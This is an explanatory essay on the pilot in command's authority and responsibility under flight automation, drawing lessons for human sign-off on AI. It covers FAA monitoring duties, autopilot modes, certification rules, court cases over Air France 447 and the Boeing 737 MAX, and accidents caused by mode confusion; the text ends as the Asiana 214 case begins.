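# The pilot in command under flight automation, and what it teaches about human sign-off on AI

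## The pilot in command and the systems that fly the aircraft

The pilot in command has final authority over a flight and legal responsibility for its operation and safety. On an airliner this is the captain, who remains responsible when the first officer takes the controls or the crew switches on the autopilot. Flight automation, meaning the systems that control or plan an aircraft's path, now does most of the steering on an ordinary airline flight, so the captain spends little of it flying by hand.

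Lawyers, doctors and engineers now approve work that an AI system has drafted, and their formal approval, or sign-off, makes them responsible for the result. Pilots have held a similar responsibility for automated flight for decades, and aviation has kept unusually good records of how this arrangement goes wrong.

Stuart Lau, a pilot and safety consultant who writes for the aviation trade publication AIN, traces the role of pilot in command to the ship's captain, who had unquestioned command of vessel, cargo and crew. Lau writes as a practitioner, not a legal historian. He says aviation had little need for such a figure before about 1930. Flying boats such as the Pan Am Clippers then brought crews large enough that somebody had to be in charge, and the American rule on the commander's authority has changed little since the 1930s. Lau also notes that the modern captain has full authority only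 during the flight itself. On the ground, an airline captain shares responsibility for planning and releasing the flight with a dispatcher, because there is time to consult before takeoff and there may be none in the air.

### Flying and monitoring

Airliners normally carry at least two pilots, and their division of work does not depend on rank. At any moment one is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path. The other is the pilot monitoring, who checks the path, the automation and the other pilot, speaks up about any deviation and steps in if necessary. Captains and first officers commonly swap these jobs from one flight to the next, so a captain may spend a whole flight as the pilot monitoring and still command it. The industry used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, promoted the newer term in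 2003 because it held that a title should describe what a pilot is doing.

The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), a guidance document for airlines, describes the duties of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring when the autopilot is on. The pilot flying remains engaged in flying and should hand over the aircraft, with a spoken assignment and a spoken acceptance, before doing anything distracting. The pilot monitoring has a script for disagreement. For example, if the aircraft is above the correct path to the runway, the pilot monitoring calls out the deviation, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and corrects it. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two such calls, an airline's procedure can have the pilot monitoring announce a takeover, take the controls and climb away from the runway.

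The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) goes a step further, stating that the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft, whether the automatic systems are on or off, because choosing and adjusting what the autopilot does counts as control. This definition establishes who is responsible, but it cannot establish whether a pilot who has watched a correct display for two hours is still paying attention.

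### One flight from take-off to landing

Three systems do most of the automatic flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold or reach a heading, an altitude or a path. The autothrottle sets engine power to control speed. The flight management system is the onboard computer that stores the route, calculates fuel, and calculates the path and speeds that the autopilot follows. Early autopilots took each command directly from a pilot. A crew can now load a flight in advance and leave the automation in control from just after take-off until the aircraft lands, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General audit of how the FAA supervises the use of automation.

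The auditors use a flight from Atlanta to Washington as an example. At the gate, the pilots enter the route into the flight management system or check one that the airline has sent to the aircraft. The pilot flying steers by hand during take-off. The autothrottle holds take-off power, and the flight director, a set of guidance bars on the pilot's display, shows the pitch and bank needed to stay on the path. Some smaller regional jets have no autothrottle, so their pilots move the thrust levers themselves throughout the flight. FAA rules forbid using the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off, unless the aircraft's manual gives a lower height and the FAA has approved it.

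During the climb, the crew usually hands the steering to the autopilot. It follows the stored route while the pilots retract the flaps, talk to controllers and look out for weather and traffic. Controllers often give instructions that differ from the stored route. A pilot then dials a new heading, speed or altitude into a panel under the windscreen, and the autopilot follows that setting instead of the stored one.

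Above 29,000 feet, aircraft fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically, down from an older minimum of 2,000, and airlines require the autopilot to hold the altitude. The flight management system tracks position and fuel. The pilots compare both with the plan and think ahead about the weather and other airports they could use.

The same computer works out where the descent should begin. The autopilot then flies an arrival route, a series of points with height and speed limits, which the aircraft locates by satellite rather than by ground beacons. By 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 automated procedures of this kind. The descent can be the busiest part of the flight for the crew. If a controller turns the aircraft off the arrival route and later sends it back, the pilots must check that the computer is again set to the right point and limits. The FAA lists this sequence among the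 situations known to produce errors.

During the approach, the autopilot can follow a radio beam or a satellite-guided path towards the runway while the pilots lower the flaps and wheels. The pilot flying then usually disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. If both the aircraft and the runway have the right equipment, the aircraft can land automatically, which crews do mainly in poor visibility.

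Senior FAA officials told the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that airline pilots use automated systems for an estimated 90 percent of flight time. The officials said no industry-wide analysis existed to validate this estimate, and only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The general picture is not in much doubt, though, because the FAA cites operational data in which pilots fly manually for only a small part of the total time, usually just at take-off and landing. The estimate doesn't measure how much work pilots do. On a 100-minute flight, it would leave ten minutes of manual flying, including take-off and landing, but the pilots would still program the systems, make choices, talk and check during the other 90.

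### Modes

To supervise the automation, a pilot has to know its mode, the setting that determines its goal, such as holding an altitude or a rate of descent. Separate modes govern the sideways path, the vertical path and engine power, so several are active at once. The flight mode annunciator, a strip on the main flight display, lists them in abbreviated form. The FAA describes it as the place to find out "who is doing what", such as whether the autopilot is following the computer's stored route or a heading the pilot has dialled in.

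An autopilot mode can have consequences that the aircraft's current behaviour does not reveal. The FAA warns about climbing at high altitude in vertical-speed mode, in which the pilot selects a rate of climb and the autopilot holds it by adjusting the nose. The engines have little power in reserve at that height. If they cannot supply enough for the selected rate, the autopilot may keep raising the nose while the aircraft loses speed and the display still shows the selected rate of climb.

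Modes also change without a new command from the pilot. Often the pilot has armed a mode in advance, and it becomes active when the aircraft meets the condition for it. After a pilot selects a descent to 10,000 feet, for example, the annunciator changes from descending to capturing the altitude and then to holding it, with no further input. The flight management computer starts other changes as the aircraft reaches points on the stored route. Reversions, in which the system drops out of one mode into another, are more awkward. On some airliners, turning the altitude selector to a new value while the aircraft is levelling off cancels the levelling-off, and the autopilot then holds whatever rate of climb or descent the aircraft had at that instant. Only a few letters change on the annunciator, and a crew that misses them may end up in mode confusion, a mismatch between what the crew believes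 the automation is doing and what it is actually doing.

One remedy is to have pilots read every mode change aloud. Some airlines found that this works well until the crew gets busy. The FAA reports that pilots then sometimes drop the callouts, so some operators ask for them only when a change is unexpected or the phase of flight is critical.

### Tasks, not aircraft

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) classifies tasks rather than whole aircraft. The agency considers a phrase like "autonomous aircraft" too broad to help anyone decide what requirements a system or its pilot should meet. The framework's four categories depend on whether the automation can perform the task, whether the pilot has to supervise it, and whether the pilot could perform the task instead. The cockpit examples below are illustrations, not FAA rulings.

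| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot perform the task? | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes | The flight director indicates pitch and bank; the pilot steers |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | The autopilot holds altitude in cruise |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | No, while it is operating | Yes | A controller regulates cabin pressure; the pilot can do it by hand if the controller fails |
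| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No | A digital engine control meters fuel; the pilot sets only the thrust |

One aircraft can have all four at the same moment, and the captain's final authority differs in each. The captain can override the autopilot's hold on altitude by cancelling, correcting or replacing what it does, but cannot override the metering of fuel, short of changing the thrust or shutting the engine down. The FAA concedes that when a task is autonomous, a pilot may find it difficult or impossible to manage a situation the designers did not foresee. It still holds the manufacturer responsible for systems that perform their intended function, and the pilot responsible for conducting the flight safely with the systems the aircraft has.

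The categories are not stages the industry is expected to pass through, either. The Air Current, an aviation news service that covered an early presentation of the framework, reported that the FAA does not assume the industry should work towards full autonomy in every case. The European regulator, by contrast, assumes in its AI plan that automation will rise steadily and that fully autonomous airliners will arrive some time after 2050. Kathy Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on the human factors of flight decks, also said at the presentation that the agency does not treat automation and AI as the same thing.

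### Bainbridge's argument

Much of an airline crew's work in cruise belongs in the supervised category. The classic account of what is wrong with that kind of work is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers see human operators as unreliable and automate every task they can. That leaves the operator to do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, monitor the automation, and take over if it fails.

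Operators need practice to keep the skills for taking over. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Unused knowledge fades too. A person who steps in suddenly also lacks the up-to-date understanding of the process that someone in control builds up along the way; Bainbridge mentions operators of manual plants who came to the control room a quarter or half an hour early to acquire it. Operators have to take over when something is probably wrong. They then need to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made them less likely to have that skill. Many plants can at least shut down in such a case, but an aircraft in the air cannot.

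Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A worse problem is that the operator is supposed to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. A person who cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, relying on skills that their successors would never acquire.

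Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and their findings are mixed. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots on autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal and more deeply when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. Ephrath also described a system that performed worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

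Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, interpret Bainbridge's term "irony" as a solution that makes a problem bigger. They argue that this also describes training and procedures, aviation's usual responses to her argument. Their claim looks too strong for flying as a whole, since automation has coincided with far fewer accidents. It is more plausible for the rare flight on which the automation fails or meets something its designers did not expect.

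Regulators accept much of her premise. The FAA tells airlines that people find it hard to watch continuously for rare errors, that pilots are often unaware when their monitoring has slipped, and that monitoring can be the last barrier before an accident. Aviation thus relies on attention that its own regulator considers hard to sustain, and gives final authority to one of the people responsible for it. When does giving final authority to a person who does little of the work make the work safer?

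## What laws and courts say about the pilot's authority and responsibility

The first paragraph of the American rule on the pilot in command, 14 CFR 91.3 (*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority as to" it. A captain who diverts to another airport uses the authority to decide and is responsible for defending the decision afterwards. If the autopilot turns the wrong way and neither pilot notices, the captain is still responsible, even without having made a decision.

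The other two paragraphs concern in-flight emergencies that require immediate action. The pilot may then break any of the general operating rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. If the FAA asks, the pilot must send it a written report of the deviation. A captain with smoke in the cabin can therefore descend without anyone's prior approval, though the regulator can examine the decision afterwards.

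The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for flying, has a similar rule in Annex 2 to its founding convention. It makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", which covers flight by the autopilot as well as by the first officer. The pilot may depart from those rules only where safety makes it absolutely necessary. A separate provision gives the pilot in command final authority.

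Rules like these establish who is responsible for a flight, but they are poor evidence of whether assigning that responsibility makes flights safer. As Lau noted, the American rule has barely changed since the 1930s, so it cannot by itself explain how much safer flying has become. There is also no comparison group, because ICAO's standard applies worldwide and airlines do not fly without a commander.

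### The dispatcher, the airline and the controller

The captain shares responsibility with the airline and the dispatcher. Under 14 CFR 121.533, the FAA rule for domestic airline flights, the airline is responsible for operational control, which means authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. Before departure, the captain and dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight.

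After take-off, the dispatcher must monitor the flight's progress, send the crew any information they need for safety, and cancel or re-plan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. A captain who thinks the planned route has become unsafe therefore does not have to persuade the dispatcher.

During the flight, the rule grants the captain full authority "without limitation", but specifies that this authority is "over other crewmembers and their duties". The captain can therefore overrule the first officer, but whether the captain can override the software depends on how the manufacturer has built the aircraft.

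For charter flights, 14 CFR 121.537 puts the airline's director of operations in the dispatcher's place. The director may delegate the work of starting, diverting or ending flights, but "may not delegate the responsibility for those functions". A professional who signs off a draft that someone else wrote is in much the same position.

Air traffic control also limits the captain's authority. Under 14 CFR 91.123, a pilot who has accepted a controller's clearance may depart from it only with a new clearance, in an emergency, or to follow an instruction from the onboard collision-avoidance system. In the last case, an automatic system takes precedence over a human controller. The pilot must still look out for other aircraft when a controller is involved. According to the case list published by Syfert, the government in *Rodriquez v. United States* (1987) relied on numerous rulings that the pilot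 is primarily responsible for avoiding a collision in visual conditions.

### What the aircraft must allow the pilot to do

Final authority over an autopilot means little if the pilot cannot switch it off. The FAA's certification rule for autopilots and autothrottles on large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1329, therefore requires quick-disconnect controls for each pilot. The autopilot disconnect must be on the control wheel or its equivalent, and the autothrottle disconnect must be on the thrust levers, so that pilots can reach them without letting go of the controls.

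A startled pilot may pull on the wheel before finding the disconnect button, so the rule forbids an autopilot that creates a potential hazard when the crew applies force against it. An autopilot that responded to the pull by trimming the tail the other way, for example, could leave the aircraft badly out of balance. In normal conditions, disconnecting the autopilot must cause no more than a minor disturbance of the flight path. It must also trigger a warning that both pilots can see and hear, distinct from every other warning in the cockpit.

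The same rule addresses mode confusion by requiring the aircraft to display the current mode, any armed mode, and any transition or reversion. The position of a switch does not count as a display. A pilot who has turned a selector to "descend" must be able to see whether the autopilot is descending.

The manufacturer must also show that a system malfunction will not put the aircraft on a hazardous path, but it may assume that the pilot begins to correct the problem within a reasonable time. The argument that the aircraft is safe therefore depends partly on the pilot. If pilots are slower to notice a fault than the manufacturer assumed, the aircraft is less safe than its certificate implies, even though everyone has complied with the rule.

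A later rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013, applies to cockpit equipment generally. Manufacturers must show that trained crews can use the equipment safely for its intended tasks. It must behave predictably and unambiguously, and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. These include ordinary mistakes by competent pilots, such as entering a wrong number or misreading a display, but not reckless or malicious acts, or slips of skill in flying by hand.

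These rules leave two gaps. First, a certification rule normally applies only to designs submitted after it takes effect, and a new version of an old model can keep some of the older requirements. As a result, not every airliner in service meets the latest standard. Second, the quick-disconnect rule covers only the autopilot and autothrottle. Other software can act on the controls while both are off, as the software at issue in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes did.

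### An early ruling on the autopilot

A pilot who breaks the operating rules can lose their licence. Other laws determine whether somebody owes damages or has committed a crime, and in applying them courts have often considered the conduct of parties other than the flight crew.

An American court considered the duties of a pilot on autopilot as early as 1949. On 18 July 1947, an army Black Widow fighter was flying over Wauseon, Ohio, at 220 miles an hour "under robot control" when it hit a small Aeronca Cub. The crash killed the Cub's 23-year-old owner, who was flying it, and his 18-year-old passenger. The army pilot claimed to have looked in every direction every 15 seconds. He said he did not know he had hit another aircraft until he returned to base.

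In *Brouse v. United States*, Judge Freed (1949) found that a negligent failure to keep a proper lookout caused the collision. He said those in charge of an aircraft under robot control had an "unavoidable" duty of constant lookout, which was particularly clear in this case because the fighter was crossing an established airway. The fighter covered more than nine-tenths of a mile every 15 seconds, so even the routine the pilot described would have left long gaps in the lookout.

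The ruling is good authority for the narrow point that switching on the autopilot does not suspend the duty to look out. The court in Freed did not discuss whether a person can keep a constant watch while a machine does the flying, which the vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge put in doubt. The court found the crew at fault, but the pilot did not have to pay. The suits were against the crew's employer, the United States, which owed $19,882.50 in all for the two deaths and the destroyed aircraft.

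### The French case over flight 447

The best-known recent case concerns Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the crew lost control. All 228 people aboard died, including the pilots. France prosecuted the airline and Airbus, which made the plane, for involuntary manslaughter.

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It identified several acts of negligence but was not certain that they had caused the crash. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterise an offence," the judge said, as quoted in Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*. The acquittal covered only the criminal charges. Bir (2026) notes in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* that it came with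 an acknowledgement of civil liability.

The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed against the acquittal. The appeal trial lasted eight weeks between September and December 2025, and on 26 November the prosecutors asked for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

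The companies had blamed pilot error. The appeal court did not rule out errors by the pilots in the four and a half minutes between the icing and the impact, but treated them as part of a chain that had begun much earlier. It found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform its customers' crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for the sensor failure and to inform them adequately. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked this chain and that "nothing can be held against" the pilots.

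This is a strong statement about the pilots, but the court was trying the companies. It could find that the companies' faults had caused the deaths without deciding what French law would have required of a captain who survived. Two courts also disagreed about causation in the same accident. The convictions may not be final, since both companies said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court, as AP reported in *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

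On 28 September 2026 a Paris court convicted another aircraft operator, the Spanish company Swiftair, of involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 crash of an aircraft it had chartered to Air Algérie. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that the fine was again the maximum of 225,000 euros.

### The American case against Boeing

Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but no US court tried the company for the deaths. The department alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, a flight-control system that could act without a command from the pilots. Boeing had presented the aircraft as an update that would need little additional pilot training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737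 Max crash* (2026). The FAA's knowledge of MCAS therefore affected what pilots would learn about the system.

The department agreed not to pursue the charge if Boeing met certain conditions, then decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal as contrary to the public interest. In May 2025 the department proposed to drop the charge in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and compliance.

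O'Connor reluctantly granted the request in November 2025. In his order, *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (District Court, N.D. Texas, 2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission of every element of the charge. He also objected that Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant instead of answering to an independent monitor. But he concluded that precedent did not let him block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors about the public interest.

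Some of the victims' families challenged the outcome and lost. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit's decision of 31 March, held that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to be consulted about the final deal, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court refused to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. By September, AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* described the federal criminal case as over and reported that payments were about to start from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' beneficiaries. Boeing was not convicted, but the Justice Department can bring the charge again if the company breaches the new agreement.

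The case still produced some evidence on who is responsible for a pilot's ignorance. The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS, but only as background to a ruling on victims' rights, and it left out much of what accident investigators examined. An earlier ruling by O'Connor matters more. He held that the people killed were victims of the fraud, which under American law required him to find that it had directly and proximately harmed them. According to Paul Cassell, a partisan source who represented the families, O'Connor reasoned that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

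O'Connor's order mentions only one person who stood trial, a technical pilot who had worked on testing the MAX. A jury acquitted him. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for failures throughout Boeing's corporate culture, and O'Connor observed that the government's own case against the company was consistent with that defence.

In a civil case against Boeing, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million in August 2026 to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the second crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

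### The moral crumple zone

Critics argue that the law makes pilots responsible for things they do not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system, even when the operator had only limited control over it. Flight 447 is one of her examples.

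*Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation* (2014), by the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett and her colleagues, describes a similar problem in the design of cockpit work. It uses "authority" to mean the job of carrying out a task, rather than the right to decide, as in aviation law. "Responsibility" means being accountable for the result. By these definitions, when an autopilot holds an altitude, the autopilot has the authority and the captain has the responsibility. The captain then has to monitor the autopilot, and each further task the automation takes over adds to that monitoring. A designer who counts only the work removed from the pilot will miss this added work.

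The usual reply is that manufacturers and airlines have duties too. Manufacturers have to provide a way to disconnect the autopilot and make its behaviour understandable, and airlines have to train their crews and control their operations. The French appeal ruling on flight 447 best supports this reply, because the court traced the crew's errors to failures by both the manufacturer and the airline and declined to blame the pilots. If the ruling stands, the strongest reading of Elish's argument, that the human operator ends up carrying the blame alone, does not describe how French criminal law treated this case.

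Her argument works better as an account of who gets blamed first. Air France and Airbus blamed the crew throughout, and a criminal court held the companies responsible only after 17 years and a reversal on appeal. Their responsibility also differs from that of a captain, who is personally responsible and may die in the accident. The French case concerned institutions, and AP reports that the father of one victim remained dissatisfied because he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time. The fine of 225,000 euros is trivial for either company. Boeing, which has not been convicted, committed more than 4,000 times as much, although that includes compensation and spending on its own safety and compliance.

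Court rulings do less to address Pritchett's concern, which is the pilot's work during the flight, because a judgment years later cannot give a crew the information or practice it lacked. Duties that take effect before departure can help provide both. A mode display that pilots can understand, or training for a known sensor fault, gives the captain a better chance of controlling what the law already holds the captain responsible for.

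## Accidents in which crews misread what the automation was doing

An airline pilot can disconnect the autopilot with one thumb, but will only do so after noticing that something is wrong. A crew in mode confusion misunderstands what the automation is doing, so it may see nothing to correct. Investigators can often reconstruct such a mistake second by second, because recorders preserve the aircraft's movements and the pilots' conversation. Four well-documented cases from 1992 to 2013 each involved a different mistake, but all happened on the approach to landing, when a crew has little height in which to recover.

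### One number with two meanings

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in cloud when it hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles from the runway. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people aboard. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) found that the aircraft had begun its descent in the right place, but at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800.

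A pilot could set the A320's descent as a slope in degrees, using flight-path-angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, using vertical-speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and display window. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as -33 and a slope of 3.3 degrees as -3.3. The letters identifying the mode were about a third the size of the numerals. The button for switching modes was in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob.

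The published approach had a slope of 5.5 percent, which the captain had correctly converted to 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet over the ground each minute, so a 3.3-degree slope (tangent 0.0577) requires a descent of about 850 feet a minute. In vertical-speed mode, entering the same two digits sets a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, almost four times as fast.

No recorder had stored the mode, and fire had destroyed the tape of the main data recorder, so the investigators worked out the mode from elevator data on a second recorder. As an A320 nears its target rate of descent, the autopilot begins to ease the nose up, which leaves a small jolt in the elevator data. With a target of 3,300 feet a minute in vertical-speed mode, the jolt should have come at about 2,250 feet a minute. In angle mode, even with the steepest angle the panel accepted, it should have come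 at about 1,965. The jolt in the recording came at about 2,250, and the Commission concluded that vertical-speed mode was almost certainly active.

Mode confusion is a probable but unproven explanation of this crash, because the pilots' beliefs are harder to establish. The Commission thought it "quite probable" that the captain meant to select an angle but forgot to change modes or pressed the wrong button. An identical button, for showing altitude in metres, was right beside the knob. But the Commission thought it equally probable that the captain knew he was in vertical-speed mode and dialled in 33 because he remembered the number from his briefing. It considered a fault in the panel very improbable.

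The aircraft lost about 2,400 feet in the 58-second descent. At the intended rate, it would have lost about 800. Radar guidance had put the aircraft to the left of the approach course, and both pilots were concentrating on getting back to it. About 20 seconds into the descent, the vertical-speed indicator should have turned amber. Its needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, and faster rates appeared only as two digits at the end of the scale. Half a minute into the descent, the captain noticed that the aircraft was speeding up and, apparently without asking why, extended the airbrakes.

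Ten seconds later, the aircraft passed a point where the procedure called for the pilots to check their height against distance. It was about 550 feet too low, and neither pilot made the check aloud. They had 18 seconds left. The captain then said "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", but the co-pilot was already talking about the approach course, and neither of them pulled up.

The co-pilot was in the best position to intervene. He had already corrected the captain's altimeter setting and warned him twice that the turn was too tight, so he was willing to speak up about a problem he had seen. Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. French law did not require one, and the FAA's *Airbus A320-111* says that Air Inter chose not to install one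 after trials of early versions produced many false alarms. The Commission thought a crew with suitable procedures would very likely have responded to its alarm, but did not conclude that the system would have prevented the crash.

The Commission listed among the causes weak cross-checking and a display that suited normal flight but was unlikely to alert a crew that had made a mistake. Airbus had taught pilots to set a value on the panel and check it on the main flight display, but the selected descent value did not appear there. The Commission recommended adding it to that display and making the panel unambiguous. According to the FAA, the panel later showed vertical speed in full, as -3300, and the flight display now includes the selected value. Air Inter fitted warning systems across its fleet in 1992 and stopped pairing two pilots who were both new to the A320.

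### Pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards the runway at Nagoya, Japan. He accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to get back down. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

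An airliner's pitch depends on the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, and the smaller elevators hinged to the back of it. The pilot moves the elevators with the control wheel, and the autopilot adjusts the angle of the stabiliser to keep the aircraft in balance. On this A300, a pilot could move the elevators against an engaged autopilot, but doing so did not cancel the autopilot's commands to the stabiliser. As the first officer pushed harder to lower the nose, the autopilot moved the stabiliser further to raise it.

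The timeline in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) shows how little time the crew had:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | The first officer triggers the go-around lever |
| 11:14:18 | The crew engages the autopilot |
| 11:14:37 | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit |
| 11:14:49 | The crew disconnects the autopilot |
| 11:15:03 | The captain takes over |
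| 11:15:25 | The stall warning sounds |

Disconnecting the autopilot did not move the stabiliser back. As the wings met the air at a steeper angle, an automatic protection added thrust, and the nose rose further, to more than 50 degrees above the horizon. The airspeed fell to 87 knots.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the crew continued the approach without knowing how far out of balance the aircraft was. A pilot who had read the mode correctly could still have made this mistake by assuming that a hard enough push would override the autopilot. The trim wheel in the cockpit turned with the stabiliser, but the pilots had to be watching it to notice. Either pilot could have stopped this sequence of events by disconnecting the autopilot within a few seconds of its engaging.

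Two weeks after the crash, Japan's regulator reminded another airline of the operating manual's caution that pushing against the autopilot in landing or go-around mode could be hazardous, and that pilots should disconnect it and take over. Airbus had already issued a modification that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot applied force to the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. But Airbus had only recommended the change, and China Airlines finished installing it more than four months after the crash. The French regulator made it compulsory in August 1994 and gave operators 24 months to comply, while the FAA gave American operators 60 days.

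FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* describes a report that faulted the flight-control design as well as the crew and its training. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission told the airline to give pilots more practice with mode changes and overrides, and to define when a captain should take over. It also wanted Airbus to let pilots overrule the autopilot safely at any height and to warn them actively about a badly placed stabiliser. The commission doubted that training alone would be enough, because people think less clearly under stress and pilots rarely use these functions.

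### An altimeter reading of minus eight feet

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed -8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the autothrottle then reduced thrust as if the aircraft was about to touch down, in a mode the crew had not selected. This led to the aircraft crashing short of the runway, killing four crew members and five passengers.

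The Dutch flight-path diagram, reprinted in AeroSafety World (2010), shows the mode change between 10:24:09 and 10:24:23, when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet and 175 knots. The autopilot continued to follow the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. With the engines at idle, it had to keep raising the nose to stay on the beam, and the aircraft slowed.

The mode display read "RETARD", the label for closing the throttles at landing, and the captain's display showed an impossible height. But idle thrust was not surprising at first. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety non-profit, notes that controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. The crew therefore needed to lose both height and speed, and closing the throttles helps with both. The throttles should have come forward again once the aircraft reached its approach speed.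 The crew had roughly a minute and a half between the mode change and the stall warning, and any of the three pilots could have called out the falling speed.

The final Dutch report attributed the accident to "a convergence of circumstances", as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. These included the controllers' handling of the approach, the faulty altimeter, the autothrottle's response, and a crew that neglected or dismissed signs that it should abandon the landing. The board asked Boeing to make the radio altimeter more reliable. It also asked regulators to have the autothrottle's response to false heights corrected and to consider an audible low-speed warning.

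James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, complains in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that the investigators blamed Boeing's design and treated the crew almost as bystanders. He also reports that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could close the throttles in flight, but judged that the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert the crew. The pilots had those warnings, which supports his criticism of them, but Boeing's reasoning also shows how much its safety case depended on somebody noticing the warnings.

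### A mode that did not control speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too high on a visual approach to San Francisco, then struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

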